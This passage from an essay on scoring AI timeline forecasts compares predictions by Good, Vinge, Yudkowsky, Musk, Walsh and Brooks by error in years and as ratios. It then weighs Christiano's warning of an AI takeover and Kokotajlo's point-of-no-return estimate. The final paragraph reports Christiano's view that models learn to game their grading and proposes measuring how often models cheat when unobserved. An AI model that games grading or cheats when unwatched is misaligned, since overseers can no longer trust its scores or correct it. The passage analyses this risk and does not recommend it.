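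Bostrom didn't say what probability he would give to HLMI not arriving before 2075. Suppose it was 20%. If HLMI does arrive before then, the evidence favours the experts by 1.125 to 1, because they gave that outcome 90% and Bostrom gave it 80%. If it arrives later or never, the evidence favours him by 2 to 1. Arrival before 2075 would therefore count slightly against Bostrom's timeline, even though many people would say it had vindicated him. It would vindicate his advice to prepare early, which he based on not knowing the date.

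### Errors in years and errors as ratios

To compare the two sides, a grader has to decide how to measure the error in a prediction. The grader can count the years between the predicted date and the real one, or divide the longer of the predicted and actual waits by the shorter. If someone predicts AGI in 10 years and it takes 20, the prediction is off by 10 years on the first measure and by a factor of 2 on the second.

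The table shows both measures for two assumed dates for AGI. AGI counts as the event everyone was predicting, which favors Good because he predicted a machine far beyond human level. Brooks's "centuries" counts as 300 years, and Walsh's 30 to 40 years counts as 35.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Error if AGI comes in 2030 | Error if AGI comes in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 52 years, or 4.3 times | 72 years, or 5.5 times |
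| Vinge, 1993 | 30 years | 7 years, or 1.2 times | 27 years, or 1.9 times |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 9 years | 20 years, or 3.2 times | 40 years, or 5.4 times |
| Musk, 2024 | 1 year | 5 years, or 6 times | 25 years, or 26 times |
| Walsh, 2015 | 35 years | 20 years, or 2.3 times | None |
| Brooks, 2014 | 300 years | 284 years, or 19 times | 264 years, or 8.3 times |

If AGI comes in 2030, Brooks's prediction is the furthest off on both measures. Musk's is closer than Walsh's in years but further off as a ratio. If AGI comes in 2050, Brooks's error in years is still more than ten times Musk's, but Musk's ratio is three times as bad as Brooks's.

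Measuring a forecast's error in years favours people who predict short waits, because a forecast of one year can miss by only a few years until a lot of time has passed. Measuring it as a ratio gives those people worse scores, including anyone who says "next year" every year. Ratios suit a question where nobody knows whether the wait is ten years or a thousand, which is how Aaronson described his own uncertainty. But a funder who hired researchers too early has paid for each extra year, so the error in years matters more for that purpose.

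Vinge's forecast does well on every measure, considering that he made it in 1993. On both dates, it is much closer than Brooks's and also closer than Good's or Yudkowsky's. Picking only Musk or only Vinge would give opposite impressions of the proponents, just as picking only Brooks or only Walsh does for the skeptics.

### Scoring a risk

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop a way to train AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The forecast period ends in November 2029. Because he predicted only a high risk, three years without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong.

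A period without a takeover would count slightly against Christiano's warning, and repeated warnings that fail can slowly reduce a forecaster's credibility. Suppose that "high" means 25% and that a skeptic says 1%. If no takeover happens, the evidence favours the skeptic by only 1.3 to 1 (99 ÷ 75). If one does, it favours Christiano by 25 to 1. Now suppose that both repeat their forecasts every three years and fifteen years pass without a takeover. Christiano's forecasts would have given that outcome about a 24% chance and the skeptic's about 95%, so the evidence would favour the skeptic by 4 to 1.

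In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Including a probability makes a forecast easier to score, but a grader in 2031 might still not know whether people had passed that point, because they could do so without noticing.

A warning can also prevent the thing it warns of. Programmers spent over a decade fixing the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits, and their work looked unnecessary when little went wrong at the start of 2000. If governments slow AI down because of warnings like Christiano's, the lack of a takeover will be weak evidence that he was wrong. Forecasters can partly guard against this by giving one probability with a particular safeguard in place and another without it, though only one of the two can be tested.

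Graders can start to evaluate Christiano's worry before 2029. His reason for it is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can measure how often models cheat on tasks when nobody seems to be checking, and whether stronger models cheat more. If Christiano and a skeptic each wrote down now the rates they expect in a year, the results would distinguish between their views sooner than three years without a takeover would.
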